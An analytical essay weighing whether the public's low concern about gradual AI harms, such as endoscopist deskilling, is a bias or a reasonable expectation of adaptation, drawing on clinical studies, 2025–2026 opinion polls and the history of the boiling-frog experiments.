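# Low public concern about gradual AI harms: a bias, or a reasonable expectation of adaptation?

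## The two views and how they differ

A gradual harm builds up through many small steps, none of them alarming by itself. Farmland loses its fertility this way, and antibiotics become less effective against bacteria. Artificial intelligence (AI) may cause similar harms. People who let software do part of their work may slowly lose the ability to do it themselves. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, humans also lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them.

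There are two competing explanations for why gradual AI harms might worry people less than a sudden disaster would. The boiling-frog view is that people mistakenly give a slow harm less weight than an equal sudden one. It is named after the tale of a frog that leaps out of hot water but stays in a pot that warms slowly. Modern biologists doubt the tale, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has applied the metaphor to AI. The adaptation view is that slow change reasonably causes less concern because there is time to adjust and fix problems. Proponents of both views agree that people give slow harms less weight. They disagree about whether this is a mistake, which depends on how much damage a slow harm does in the end, once people have responded to it.

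### An endoscopist who works with AI

Suppose a doctor performs colonoscopies, using a camera on a flexible tube to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. On most days, software analyses the video and marks suspicious spots on her screen, and her detection rate stays good. On days without the software, her rate is slightly lower than it used to be, and the gap grows over time.

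Something close to this may have happened in Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. After that, whether the software was on depended on the examination date, so the same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked both with and without it. In the three months before the change, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without the software, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the software on, the rate was 25.3%. Assisted results looked better in a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, where doctors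 found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used software and 46.6% when they did not.

The Polish result is fragile. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity and nearly doubled the number of examinations in the later period. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as they would if those starting rates had been partly luck. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and treats this study as an early signal.

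A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rougher measure than adenomas. Among the experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the software was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, which was not a significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using software on other days, whereas their own had stopped using it, so the loss may be real but temporary. The endoscopist in the example is therefore a plausible case, but not an established one.

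The claim that the endoscopist's decline is a harm also needs an argument. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, see no problem in losing a skill that technology has made truly obsolete, such as manual gear-changing. They do see a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. They studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied on automated software for years. Neither the accountants nor their managers noticed the loss of skill until the firm switched to less automated software and its accountants could not carry out one of their own processes. By this test, the endoscopist's decline is harmful as long as she must cope when the software breaks down or catch growths that it misses.

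### Why people might miss a slow harm

If her unaided rate really did fall by six points, she could hardly tell from her own records. In the Polish data, 19 doctors shared 795 examinations, or about 42 each over three months. With so few, chance alone typically moves a doctor's rate by about seven points up or down. Budzyń and colleagues also report adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so a run of young patients would lower her rate even if her skill had not changed.

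The geographer Jared Diamond, in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, a lecture version of an argument in his book *Collapse* (2005), calls a slow trend hidden by noisy fluctuations "creeping normalcy" (more often "creeping normality"). Each year is only slightly worse than the one before, so people's idea of a normal year gets slightly worse too, and decades may pass before someone realises how much better things once were. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly had described this change in standards in 1995 as "shifting baselines". Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks of its early career as normal and measured losses from there. In general, a shifting baseline is a standard of what is normal that moves with recent conditions, so that the total change goes unseen.

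The Polish figures show how easily this happens even to people who measure. The 25.3% rate with the software is 2.9 points above the unaided rate in the same months, but 3.1 points below the unaided rate before the software arrived, though the latter difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the celebrated trials of detection software made the first comparison, which favors the software, because the doctors in the unaided arm had already been working with AI.

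A version of the boiling-frog view written for AI comes from Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They give the name trajectory neglect to the underestimation of harms that depend on a long history of use, when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents. They see three obstacles:

- A gradual change leaves nothing to point at, whereas anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer from a chatbot.
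- Causes are hard to separate. If someone grows lonelier while using an AI companion, the companion may be causing the loneliness, or the loneliness may be why they use it.
- Measuring a slow change means first choosing an outcome, a duration and a baseline, and people can dispute each choice.

In their position paper, Li and colleagues explain why neglect would be unsurprising, but they do not measure how much of it there is. Their argument is aimed at safety assessment practices more than at public opinion, and they concede that not every change in a user is a harm.

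There are more general reasons to expect ordinary people to misjudge gradual harms. *Tipping points ahead?* reviews experiments on climate beliefs, which have repeatedly found that laypeople underestimate accumulation and feedback. Researchers link this to a weaker sense of urgency. *Cognitive bias and how to improve sustainable decision making* suggests that evolution probably did not equip people to feel alarm at slow or abstract dangers they cannot see, hear or feel. This evolutionary explanation is a conjecture, and it does not show how large the effect is today.

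Sensible people can make this mistake, because each judgement ("this month is about as good as last month") can be correct while the overall conclusion is badly wrong. The mistake becomes serious if harm can reach a point where correcting it is impossible or much harder. In endoscopy, that point might come when the last doctors who learned to work without software retire and nobody is left to teach the others.

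### Why slow harms might deserve less worry

People often have time to adapt to a slow harm by changing their behaviour, technology or institutions in ways that reduce the harm itself, whereas a sudden harm does its damage before anyone can respond. Stefan Schubert uses the term "sleepwalk bias" for the error of ignoring this adaptation and assuming that a bad trend will simply continue.

How much room there is depends on two delays. The detection lag is the time between the start of a harm and its general recognition. The correction lag is the time between recognition and an effective response. Endoscopy illustrates both. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advised caution about deskilling in 2019, before the Polish centres had the software. If the harm began there at the end of 2021, the first published evidence came more than three and a half years later, in August 2025.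 A larger trial followed within a year, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that the European society has now issued a curriculum for the safe use of AI in the field. A defender of the adaptation view would see this as the system working, because specialists expected the problem, looked for it and began to prepare a response while any damage was still a matter of a few percentage points. But the correction lag has not ended, because nobody has yet shown that a curriculum restores lost skill.

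In its strongest form, the adaptation view holds that most people can ignore most slow harms as long as a few people with data and authority do not. It accepts that adaptation may be incomplete, so it judges a harm by what remains after adaptation, plus what people suffered in the meantime. If this total is much smaller for slow harms than for sudden ones, a well-informed person would worry less about the slow ones.

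The accounting firm's experience is consistent with both views. After the disruption, its accounting manager still thought the software highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on complacency that had caught his team off guard, which suggests that the firm could cope with the harm. Rinta-Kahila (2024), who led the case study, concludes more pessimistically that the gains in efficiency overshadowed an abstract concern about expertise until the problems arrived. Knowing about a problem doesn't guarantee action either. Diamond thinks the most common failure is that a society doesn't even try to solve a problem it has perceived, often because a few people profit greatly from it while the losses are spread thinly over everyone else.

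### Adaptation and normalization

Complaints about a slow harm may die down because people have dealt with it, or only because they have got used to it. In the second case, called normalization, people stop remarking on the harm although it has not shrunk.

The clearest evidence that people can stop remarking on a harm without adapting to it comes from research on weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found that social media users quickly stopped commenting on once-extreme temperatures after repeated exposure. Their baseline for normal weather came from recent years rather than longer history; *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* (2025) puts the adjustment at about five years. But the mood of their posts in such weather stayed as bad as before. If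 people had adapted, by whatever means, their discomfort should have faded too, so Moore and colleagues conclude that normalization explains the drop in comments. When they applied this moving baseline to climate projections, the apparent anomaly stayed close to zero throughout the century despite large absolute warming. The tone of a post is a rough measure of harm, but the 2025 paper notes that suicide rates and emergency department visits also show no adaptation to rising temperatures.

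Normalization can even keep a harm from being counted as one. *Is Antimicrobial Resistance a Slowly Emerging Disaster?* discusses the worry that, if a disaster must be a departure from what is normal, a slow one may never qualify, since each period will seem normal until the end point arrives. It is adaptation if the endoscopist's hospital reserves some days for unaided practice and her rate climbs back to 28%, but normalization if her colleagues come to think of 22% as what a doctor manages without software. Patients in the waiting room can't tell the two apart, so the harm has to be measured separately from the reaction to it.

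### Three questions in one dispute

People who debate the public's response to gradual AI harms tend to conflate three questions. Is concern about these harms low? If it is, do people worry little because they expect adaptation? And is that expectation accurate?

Low concern by itself supports neither view. Someone may worry little about the endoscopist's unaided skill because they have never heard of the issue, consider the skill obsolete, or have more pressing worries. As an account of what people think, the adaptation view requires that they expect some correction, even if they only vaguely trust hospitals to check on their doctors. Surveys that measure concern but not this expectation cannot show which view is right.

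Whether the low concern is a bias is a further issue. A bias here means a lower weight that the expected residual harm does not justify. Some invented numbers make the definition concrete. Imagine two harms, each of which would do 100 units of damage if nobody responded. The sudden one leaves no time to respond, so its expected residual harm is 100. For the slow one, suppose there is a 70% chance that people correct it after it has done 20 units of damage, and a 30% chance that it passes the point of no return and does all 100. Leaving aside what the correction costs, its expected residual harm is

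0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44.

Worrying 44% as much about the slow harm as about the sudden one is justified, so someone who worries only a tenth as much is biased. If the chance of correction rises to 95%, the justified weight drops to 24%. A discount alone therefore doesn't show bias. The boiling-frog view holds only if the discount is too large, and judging that requires some estimate of how often and how early correction comes.

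On this definition a person can overlook a slow harm completely and still have about the right level of worry. A patient who has never given a thought to her doctor's unaided detection rate loses little by it if the hospital monitors that rate and acts on it. Her calm is justified by the work of other people, whether or not she knows of it. (She may simply be lucky, and a good test would have to separate luck from well-placed trust.)

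A reasonable expectation of adaptation can also turn out wrong. For example, a hospital director in 2021 might decide to buy detection software. Randomised trials show that it raises detection, the professional society has already warned about deskilling, and the medical profession regularly audits its own work. She expects any loss of skill to be noticed and fixed, which is sensible on this evidence. She could still be wrong, because the audits may count only assisted examinations or the supplier may withdraw the product at short notice. Her error would not be a sign of bias, since her judgement was fair, just as a careless optimist who happens to be right has not judged well. History can show how often slow harms ended badly, but showing bias also requires knowing what people had reason to expect at the time.

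Another difficulty with the adaptation view grows as more people accept it. Societies correct harms because some people worry enough to measure them, publish the results and press for change. Expecting adaptation may be accurate while a few specialists still worry, but it could become inaccurate if they also came to expect it and relaxed.

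## How concerned the public is about gradual AI harms

Both views start from the premise that people worry little about gradual AI harms. Whether that is true depends on what counts as concern. Pollsters can ask people whether a harm worries them, ask them to rank it against the country's other problems, or find out what they would do or give up to prevent it. In the United States, where most of the recent polling comes from, these measures give different results. Stated worry about AI is high, but almost nobody names AI as the country's main problem, and the evidence on action is limited and mixed.

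### Stated worry

General worry about AI has grown since 2021. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted on 22–28 June 2026. In it, 52% said the spread of AI in everyday life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, while concern among younger adults is still rising.

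A poll question about AI in general can't distinguish concern about slow harms from concern about sudden ones, because respondents may be thinking of lost jobs, faked videos or machines that escape human control. A few pollsters have asked about slow harms directly. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a June 2025 survey in which about half of adults said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively and to form meaningful relationships, while far fewer expected an improvement.

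Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found even more worry in a poll that Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center ran on 14–18 May 2026. 69% said AI would weaken bonds between people, either a lot (33%) or somewhat (36%). When respondents had to choose between two statements, 64% agreed that AI would "undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life" by replacing people in most tasks, and 36% agreed that it would help people find greater purpose by freeing them from routine ones. Those two answers add up to 100%, so they must include people with no settled opinion, and the 64% probably overstates firm belief. It is also unclear who the respondents were, because Rainie and Anderson call them US adults in the text but "adult LLM users" in the source notes (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system behind chatbots).

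The same poll suggests that people notice some of the change in themselves. Among users of these systems, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts. But feeling dependent is different from having lost a skill, and the endoscopist in the earlier example could lose several points of her detection rate without noticing.

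The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a rough comparison between kinds of harm. The center surveyed 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 16 June and 19 July 2026, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. It asked what impact, from very positive to very negative, they expected AI to have on six areas over the next 10 years. The share expecting a negative impact was lowest for "education and skill-development", at 40%, while 29% expected a positive one. The negative shares for the other areas were 48% for the environment, 51% for the accuracy of online news, 58% for jobs, 61% for children's safety online and 69% for privacy.

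People show no clear tendency to worry less about the slower harms on the list. The result for skills might suggest one, but the 40% combines opposite expectations, because the item covers AI tutoring as well as the loss of abilities. Privacy, the area that worried people most, can also erode slowly. Li and colleagues use it as one of their main examples of an accumulating harm, because details that a user shares for separate tasks reveal more once someone combines them. Mental health, where harm could also build up slowly, fell in the middle. In the previous round, in February and March 2026, 48% of 1,330 respondents expected AI to damage it.

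There is also little sign so far that people are getting used to AI the way they get used to strange weather. If they were, worry should have fallen as the technology spread, but over five years it rose. Worry has levelled off among people over 30, which may be the beginning of normalization, or those people may have made up their minds by 2023. Polls are also poor at detecting normalization because the interviewer raises the subject, and someone who has stopped remarking on a harm can still say it bothers them when asked.

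### Rank among national problems

Few Americans name AI as the country's top problem when a survey doesn't prompt them. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. The 2026 monthly results in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* have no row for AI, and the nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, has drawn at most 1% since April.

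Other pollsters get similar results. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, report that Pew asked 2,779 registered voters on 6–12 July 2026 which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Economic issues came first with 29%, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) gave 1,500 likely voters in contested districts, who aren't a national sample, a list of issues that included AI. Only 1% picked AI as the top priority for Congress.

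A question that allows only one answer records each person's top concern, not how much they worry about other issues, so the difference between the 1% and the 52% doesn't show that the worry is shallow. On the same Navigator list, housing also got 1% and the conflict with Iran got 2%. When the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) let registered voters rate each issue separately before the November midterms, about seven in ten wanted Congress to give high priority to ending the war with Iran. The two polls covered different voters in different months, but that hardly explains a gap of nearly 70 points.

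AI also rates higher with the change of format. According to the National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about four in ten voters in the AP-NORC poll wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority. About eight in ten said the same of the cost of living, and about three in ten of ending military aid to Israel, which makes AI a middling priority.

Stated importance rises again when a poll asks only about AI. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many wanted the government to protect workers. So the share of Americans who treat AI as an important public matter is about 1%, 40% or 80%, depending on the question format. None of these figures is wrong,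 so people can cite the first to claim that concern is low or the last to deny it.

AI's low spontaneous rank extends beyond the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, although various polls find around 60% of people concerned about losing control of AI. AI might gradually worsen two of the higher-ranked problems, mental health and unemployment. Someone who fears that AI will slowly take away office work may well answer "unemployment", and the pollster won't record a concern about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people do mix AI into other grievances this way.

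Even if the public ranked gradual AI harms low, that would not show bias. Someone who can't pay this month's rent has good reason to rank prices above the harm chatbots may do to critical thinking over ten years, even if they judge that harm accurately.

### Willingness to act

Most Americans want more AI regulation. In the summer round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. But respondents could say so without giving anything up. In the AP-NORC poll on AI, most adults also rated economic growth as highly important, and about half rated technological innovation that way, but they were not asked how much of either they would give up for regulation. Answers given without such a tradeoff are closer to stated worry than to willingness to pay.

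On the whole, people have not acted on a fear of dependence by using AI less. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans are using AI more while their views of it sour. In that poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 51% said they used AI to research topics, up from 37% a year earlier, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). Over the same year, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

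However, reported AI use fell between the winter and summer rounds of the Annenberg survey. The share of respondents who said they used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Nearly all the respondents took part in both rounds, so a change in the sample is an unlikely cause. Summer holidays are a more likely one, and ruling them out would require another winter round.

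People who keep using AI may still be sincerely worried about it. Most people in Rainie and Anderson's poll also described good experiences, such as learning new things or getting better advice than friends or family might have given. They may think the personal benefit is worth some dependence. They may also think that the harm to society depends on what millions of other people do, so their own restraint would make no difference.

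The clearest resistance is to new data centres. Opposition to building them in the respondent's own area grew from 49% to 61% in four months, and the Annenberg researchers found an equally large shift among people they had interviewed twice. But the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Something other than rising fear of AI must therefore have driven the increase in opposition. Electricity bills and the environment are plausible reasons, and data centres had also become an issue in major political races. People may be willing to fight the AI industry locally in ways that do nothing about gradual harms.

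People may also fail to act because they feel powerless, an explanation that fits neither view. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the AP that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he could picture running day and night on the interstate. But he added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He isn't underrating the danger, and he doesn't seem to expect anybody to correct it. One interview can't show how common his attitude is, but a survey that recorded only his inaction would count him as unconcerned.

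### Present harms and distant catastrophes

In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people worry more about the damage AI does day by day than about AI wiping out humanity. Li and colleagues claim that accumulating harms get less attention than catastrophes, partly because a catastrophe is easier to picture. If this held for the general public, Hoes and Gilardi should have found the reverse.

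The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about the benefits of AI. Hoes and Gilardi wanted to know whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present problems, and they found that it did not. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe, but participants still worried much more about present problems, including biased decisions and job losses.

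Trippenbach and colleagues got a compatible result when they tested campaign messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. Responding well to a message doesn't mean someone would join a campaign. Although the researchers want to build public pressure for AI regulation, they also regard extinction as a serious risk, so they had no obvious motive to find that warnings about it were the least effective.

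Both studies therefore count against the idea that catastrophes crowd out everyday harms in the public's worries. But neither study compared slow harms with sudden ones. Present harms can be separate, identifiable events, as when an algorithm wrongly rejects a job applicant, and a catastrophe can arrive slowly, as the gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts. People may also worry less about extinction simply because they think it improbable, which wouldn't show how the speed of a harm affects their concern.

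The second half of Li and colleagues' argument, that identifiable incidents also draw attention away from slow harms, holds up better. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of expert warnings about extinction, then picked up in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a crude measure of concern, and this is one episode, but it fits a public that reacts to vivid events close to home. Such a public would pay little attention to the slow weakening of people's judgement, even though it also pays little attention to distant catastrophes.

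### Do people expect adaptation?

None of the poll questions described so far measures whether people expect society to correct gradual AI harms, and the adaptation view depends on their expecting this. None of the questions asks unworried people why they are unworried, either.

Rainie and Anderson's poll comes closest to measuring whether the public expects people to adapt. Only 15% of respondents were confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, while 55% were not. Also, 15% were confident that most people would use AI appropriately (50% were not), and 15% that most people would maintain their motivation and sense of purpose (46% were not). These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public is relaxed because it trusts people to adapt. They don't rule it out, since someone could expect critical thinking to decline at first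 and then recover once schools changed how they teach.

In April 2026 the same centre published a canvass of technology pioneers, policymakers and scholars, who stressed that institutions urgently need to change so that individuals keep control of their lives. Their arguments are useful, but the respondents were not a random sample of experts, so the canvass can't be used to estimate how many experts hold a given opinion.

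Satisfaction with regulation is another indirect clue. If people are calm because they trust the authorities, calmer groups should also be more satisfied with regulation. The Annenberg figures for summer 2026 allow a rough check.

| Group | Expect a negative impact on education and skills | Say government regulates AI about the right amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 49% | 15% |
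| Light users | 42% | 21% |
| Heavy users | 31% | 29% |
| Democrats | 46% | 12% |
| Independents | 41% | 30% |
| Republicans | 33% | 31% |
| Aged 18–29 | 51% | 18% |
| Aged 30–49 | 44% | 24% |
| Aged 50–64 | 37% | 25% |
| Aged 65 and over | 29% | 22% |

Heavy users and Republicans are less worried about skills and more satisfied with regulation, as the adaptation view would predict. The pattern is weaker elsewhere. People over 65 are the least worried group in the table, but they are slightly less satisfied with regulation than those aged 30 to 64. Even among heavy users, 63% think the government has done too little. People who answer "about the right amount" may trust the regulators, or they may see nothing to regulate. Party loyalty may also explain some of the difference, since a Republican president opposes slowing AI down.

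The result for heavy users is open to both interpretations. They are the most exposed to any loss of skill, yet they worry about it least. On the boiling-frog view, they have got used to a change that outsiders can still see. But they also know the tools best, and many of them presumably use AI so much because they already liked it. In the winter round, they were almost as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm mental health (45% compared with 47%). A poll that followed the same people from their first use of AI could show whether their worry fades as they use it more.

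The adaptation view also assumes that people see the change as slow, and most Americans do not see AI that way. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its pace was about right and 8% said too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said the same in February 2026, with 16% unsure. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected. But these people were judging the technology, and a person can consistently think that AI models improve too quickly while their users' skills decline slowly. To learn how speed affects worry, researchers would have to describe the same harm to two groups, telling one that it would arrive within two years and the other that it would arrive over twenty. The University of Zurich experiments came close, but their headlines changed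 the kind of harm along with its timing.

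## What frogs do in slowly heated water

Physiologists in nineteenth-century Germany exposed frogs to the same harm at different speeds by varying how fast they heated the water. Pollsters have not yet tested how people respond to the same harm arriving at different speeds. Some of the physiologists did kill frogs by slow heating, as in the boiling-frog tale, though the frogs died at under 40 °C, far below boiling. This required much slower heating than in the tests that modern critics cite against the tale.

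### The German experiments

In 1869 Friedrich Goltz was looking for the seat of the soul. He put frogs in water and heated it from 17.5 °C to 56 °C in about ten minutes, or roughly 3.8 °C a minute. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed where it was, but an intact frog tried to escape once the water reached 25 °C.

Three years later Heinzmann, a medical student in Jena, slowed the heating about twentyfold in *Ueber die Wirkung sehr allmäliger Aenderungen thermischer Reize auf die Empfindungsnerven* (1872). It was already known that heat or pressure can destroy a nerve that drives muscles without causing a twitch, if it builds up slowly enough, and that an electric current that changes slowly enough has no effect on such a nerve. Heinzmann wanted to know whether the nerves that carry sensation behave the same way, so that a frog could die of heat without ever trying to escape.

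He began with frogs whose cerebral hemispheres he had destroyed. He hung each one so that a single leg dipped into water, which he heated with a gas flame the size of a lentil. In one trial the water warmed from 23 °C to 38.6 °C in 80 minutes, and the leg became rigid without moving. He then dipped in the other leg, which reacted vigorously. This is the best comparison in his paper, because both legs belonged to the same frog and were exposed to similar heat, one slowly and the other suddenly. In another trial the temperature accidentally jumped by 1 °C, and the frog moved.

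Heinzmann found intact frogs harder to test. When he hung one from a hook through its jaw, it grabbed at the hook and tried to escape, so he eventually sat his frogs on moss in a glass basin, behind a cardboard screen with peepholes. In his twelfth experiment, the water warmed from 23 °C to 39 °C in 95 minutes, about 0.17 °C a minute. The frog was free to jump away throughout but sat still, and by the end it was rigid from heat, a condition he found to be fatal. He got much the same result in several more trials.

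However, he does not report how often frogs spoiled the experiment by moving. He mentions that very many trials with intact frogs failed, and that a slammed door or a falling object could make a frog move. Every trial with heating faster than about 0.3 °C a minute failed. His handling of the failures is also questionable. In a parallel series he cooled frogs until they froze, and one tried to escape at −4 °C although he had noticed no jolt, noise or sudden drop in temperature. He attributed this to the kind of voluntary movement that had often ruined his trials, but a voluntary movement away from dangerous cold is an escape. His paper is therefore good evidence that a frog can sit still until the heat kills it, but not that frogs usually do.

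In 1875, Carl Fratscher warmed the water even more slowly. He heated it around one uninjured frog from 20 °C to 38 °C in 2 hours and 16 minutes, and around another from 20.3 °C to 36.5 °C in 2 hours and 19 minutes. Both stayed in the water and eventually stopped breathing. For a third frog, he warmed the water from 21 °C to 25 °C in 31 minutes, then used a larger flame to warm it from 26 °C to 29 °C in only 5 minutes. During the faster warming, the frog became very agitated and tried to get out, though the water was much cooler than the other two had stayed in. This suggests that the speed of warming triggered the reaction, but the trial used only one frog.

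The American biologist William Thompson Sedgwick reviewed these experiments in the 1880s and thought Goltz and Heinzmann had disagreed because they heated the water at different rates. He concluded that even a normal frog makes no reflex movement if the heating is gradual enough, but that a somewhat faster rate, still fairly called gradual, will disturb it.

### From a dead frog to a boiled one

The psychologist Edward Wheeler Scripture turned heating into boiling. He wrote in *The New Psychology* (1897) that "a live frog can actually be boiled without a movement" if the water warms slowly enough. As proof he cited an experiment in which the temperature rose by 0.002 °C a second and the frog was dead after two and a half hours. Two and a half hours is 9,000 seconds, so the water warmed by

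0.002 × 9,000 = 18 °C.

A frog that started at 20 °C would have finished at 38 °C, which matches Fratscher's first frog so closely that Fratscher is probably Scripture's source. Scripture was wrong to say that the frog was boiled, because bringing the water to the boil at that rate would have taken more than 11 hours. Some sceptics have dismissed the whole experiment on these grounds, but 38 °C is hot enough to kill a frog, and Scripture was right that it died.

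Writers later used the story for very different causes. In 1960 Walter Trohan used it in the *Chicago Tribune* to warn that a thaw in the Cold War might harm Americans before they noticed. Survivalists told it in 1980 about the coming collapse of civilisation, libertarians have told it about the erosion of civil liberties, and Al Gore told it about global warming in his 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*. The story fits all these causes because it gives no way to tell which slow changes are dangerous, so anyone who already believes a trend is harmful can compare the public to the frog.

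### The modern rejection

Modern biologists have mostly called the tale false. In 1995 the Harvard biologist Douglas Melton told *Fast Company* that a frog put into boiling water would die, and that one put into cold water would "jump before it gets hot". George Zug, curator of reptiles and amphibians at the National Museum of Natural History, said that a frog would certainly get out if it had a way to. In 2002 the zoologist Victor Hutchison, who had studied how amphibians cope with heat, called the tale "entirely incorrect".

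Baird (2012), in *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety*, goes further and claims that a frog will try to jump out however slowly the water warms. Baird is a physicist, and his source is the *Fast Company* article. His claim is much stronger than the evidence supports. Hutchison described a rate of about 1 °C a minute, around six times as fast as Heinzmann's. Heinzmann never managed to keep a frog still at even a third of Hutchison's rate, so he would have expected Hutchison's frogs to be active.

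Hutchison was describing tests of the critical thermal maximum, the temperature at which an animal's body stops working properly. Kingsolver and Umbanhowar explain the procedure in *The analysis and interpretation of critical temperatures* (2018). A researcher lets the animal settle at a starting temperature, warms it at a controlled rate, and records the temperature at which it fails. Failure may mean muscle spasms, collapse, or being unable to turn over when placed on its back. A frog may struggle to get out before then, but the test doesn't measure when it would have left.

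The result also depends on the speed of the test. Suppose an animal's risk of failing in any given minute depends only on its temperature at that moment, and call this risk M. If the temperature rises steadily by r degrees a minute from a starting point T₀, the share of animals still functioning at temperature T is

S(T) = exp(−(1/r) ∫ M(x) dx), with the integral running from T₀ to T.

Animals warmed more slowly spend more minutes at each temperature, so they have more chances to fail. If 90% of animals reached a certain temperature without failing when warmed at 1 °C a minute, only about 53% (0.9 to the sixth power) would reach it at a sixth of that speed. The simplified model ignores accumulated stress and any hardening to heat. A version that Kingsolver and Umbanhowar fitted to data on tsetse flies accounted for 58% of the variation in the temperature at which the flies failed.

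Heinzmann noticed that a frog's leg dipped briefly into water at 70 °C could still feel, while slow warming made legs rigid at about 37 °C. Slow heating therefore gives a frog more time to leave, but if the frog stays, a lower temperature can kill it.

### Bullfrogs with a way out

A better test of the tale is to warm frogs slowly, give them an exit and record when they leave. Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020) did this with young American bullfrogs in *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*. They warmed each frog in a metal cylinder with a half-open lid that the frog could easily push aside. All 15 fully hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C. Heating rates varied between 0.17 and 0.87 °C a minute, with no discernible effect on the temperature at which the frogs left.

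In a separate test without an exit, fully hydrated bullfrogs lost the ability to right themselves at 36.8 °C on average, less than one degree above the temperature at which bullfrogs left when they had an exit. Slower warming lowered this limit, as the model above predicts, but did not change the exit temperature. Slow heating may therefore shrink the margin for escape even if frogs still try to leave at the same temperature.

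The researchers had dried 15 of the frogs to 80% of their fully hydrated weight. Seven of these left through the exit at an average of 31.3 °C, but the other eight stayed in the cylinder and died, although frogs this dry can still move. Guevara-Molina and colleagues suggest that the frogs may have lost their sense of the danger. They also point out that staying put can be sensible for a dried-out frog sheltering under a stone, because moving may lower its chances of survival.

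| Experiment | Heating rate (°C a minute) | What intact frogs did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goltz, 1869 | 3.8 | Tried to escape from 25 °C |
| Heinzmann, twelfth experiment, 1872 | 0.17 | Sat still up to 39 °C and became rigid |
| Fratscher, first two frogs, 1875 | 0.12–0.13 | Stayed in the water and stopped breathing |
| Fratscher, third frog, 1875 | 0.13, then 0.6 | Tried to escape after the heating sped up |
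| Hutchison's description, 2002 | About 1 | Grew more active and tried to escape |
| Guevara-Molina and colleagues, 2020 | 0.17–0.87 | All hydrated frogs left the dry container |

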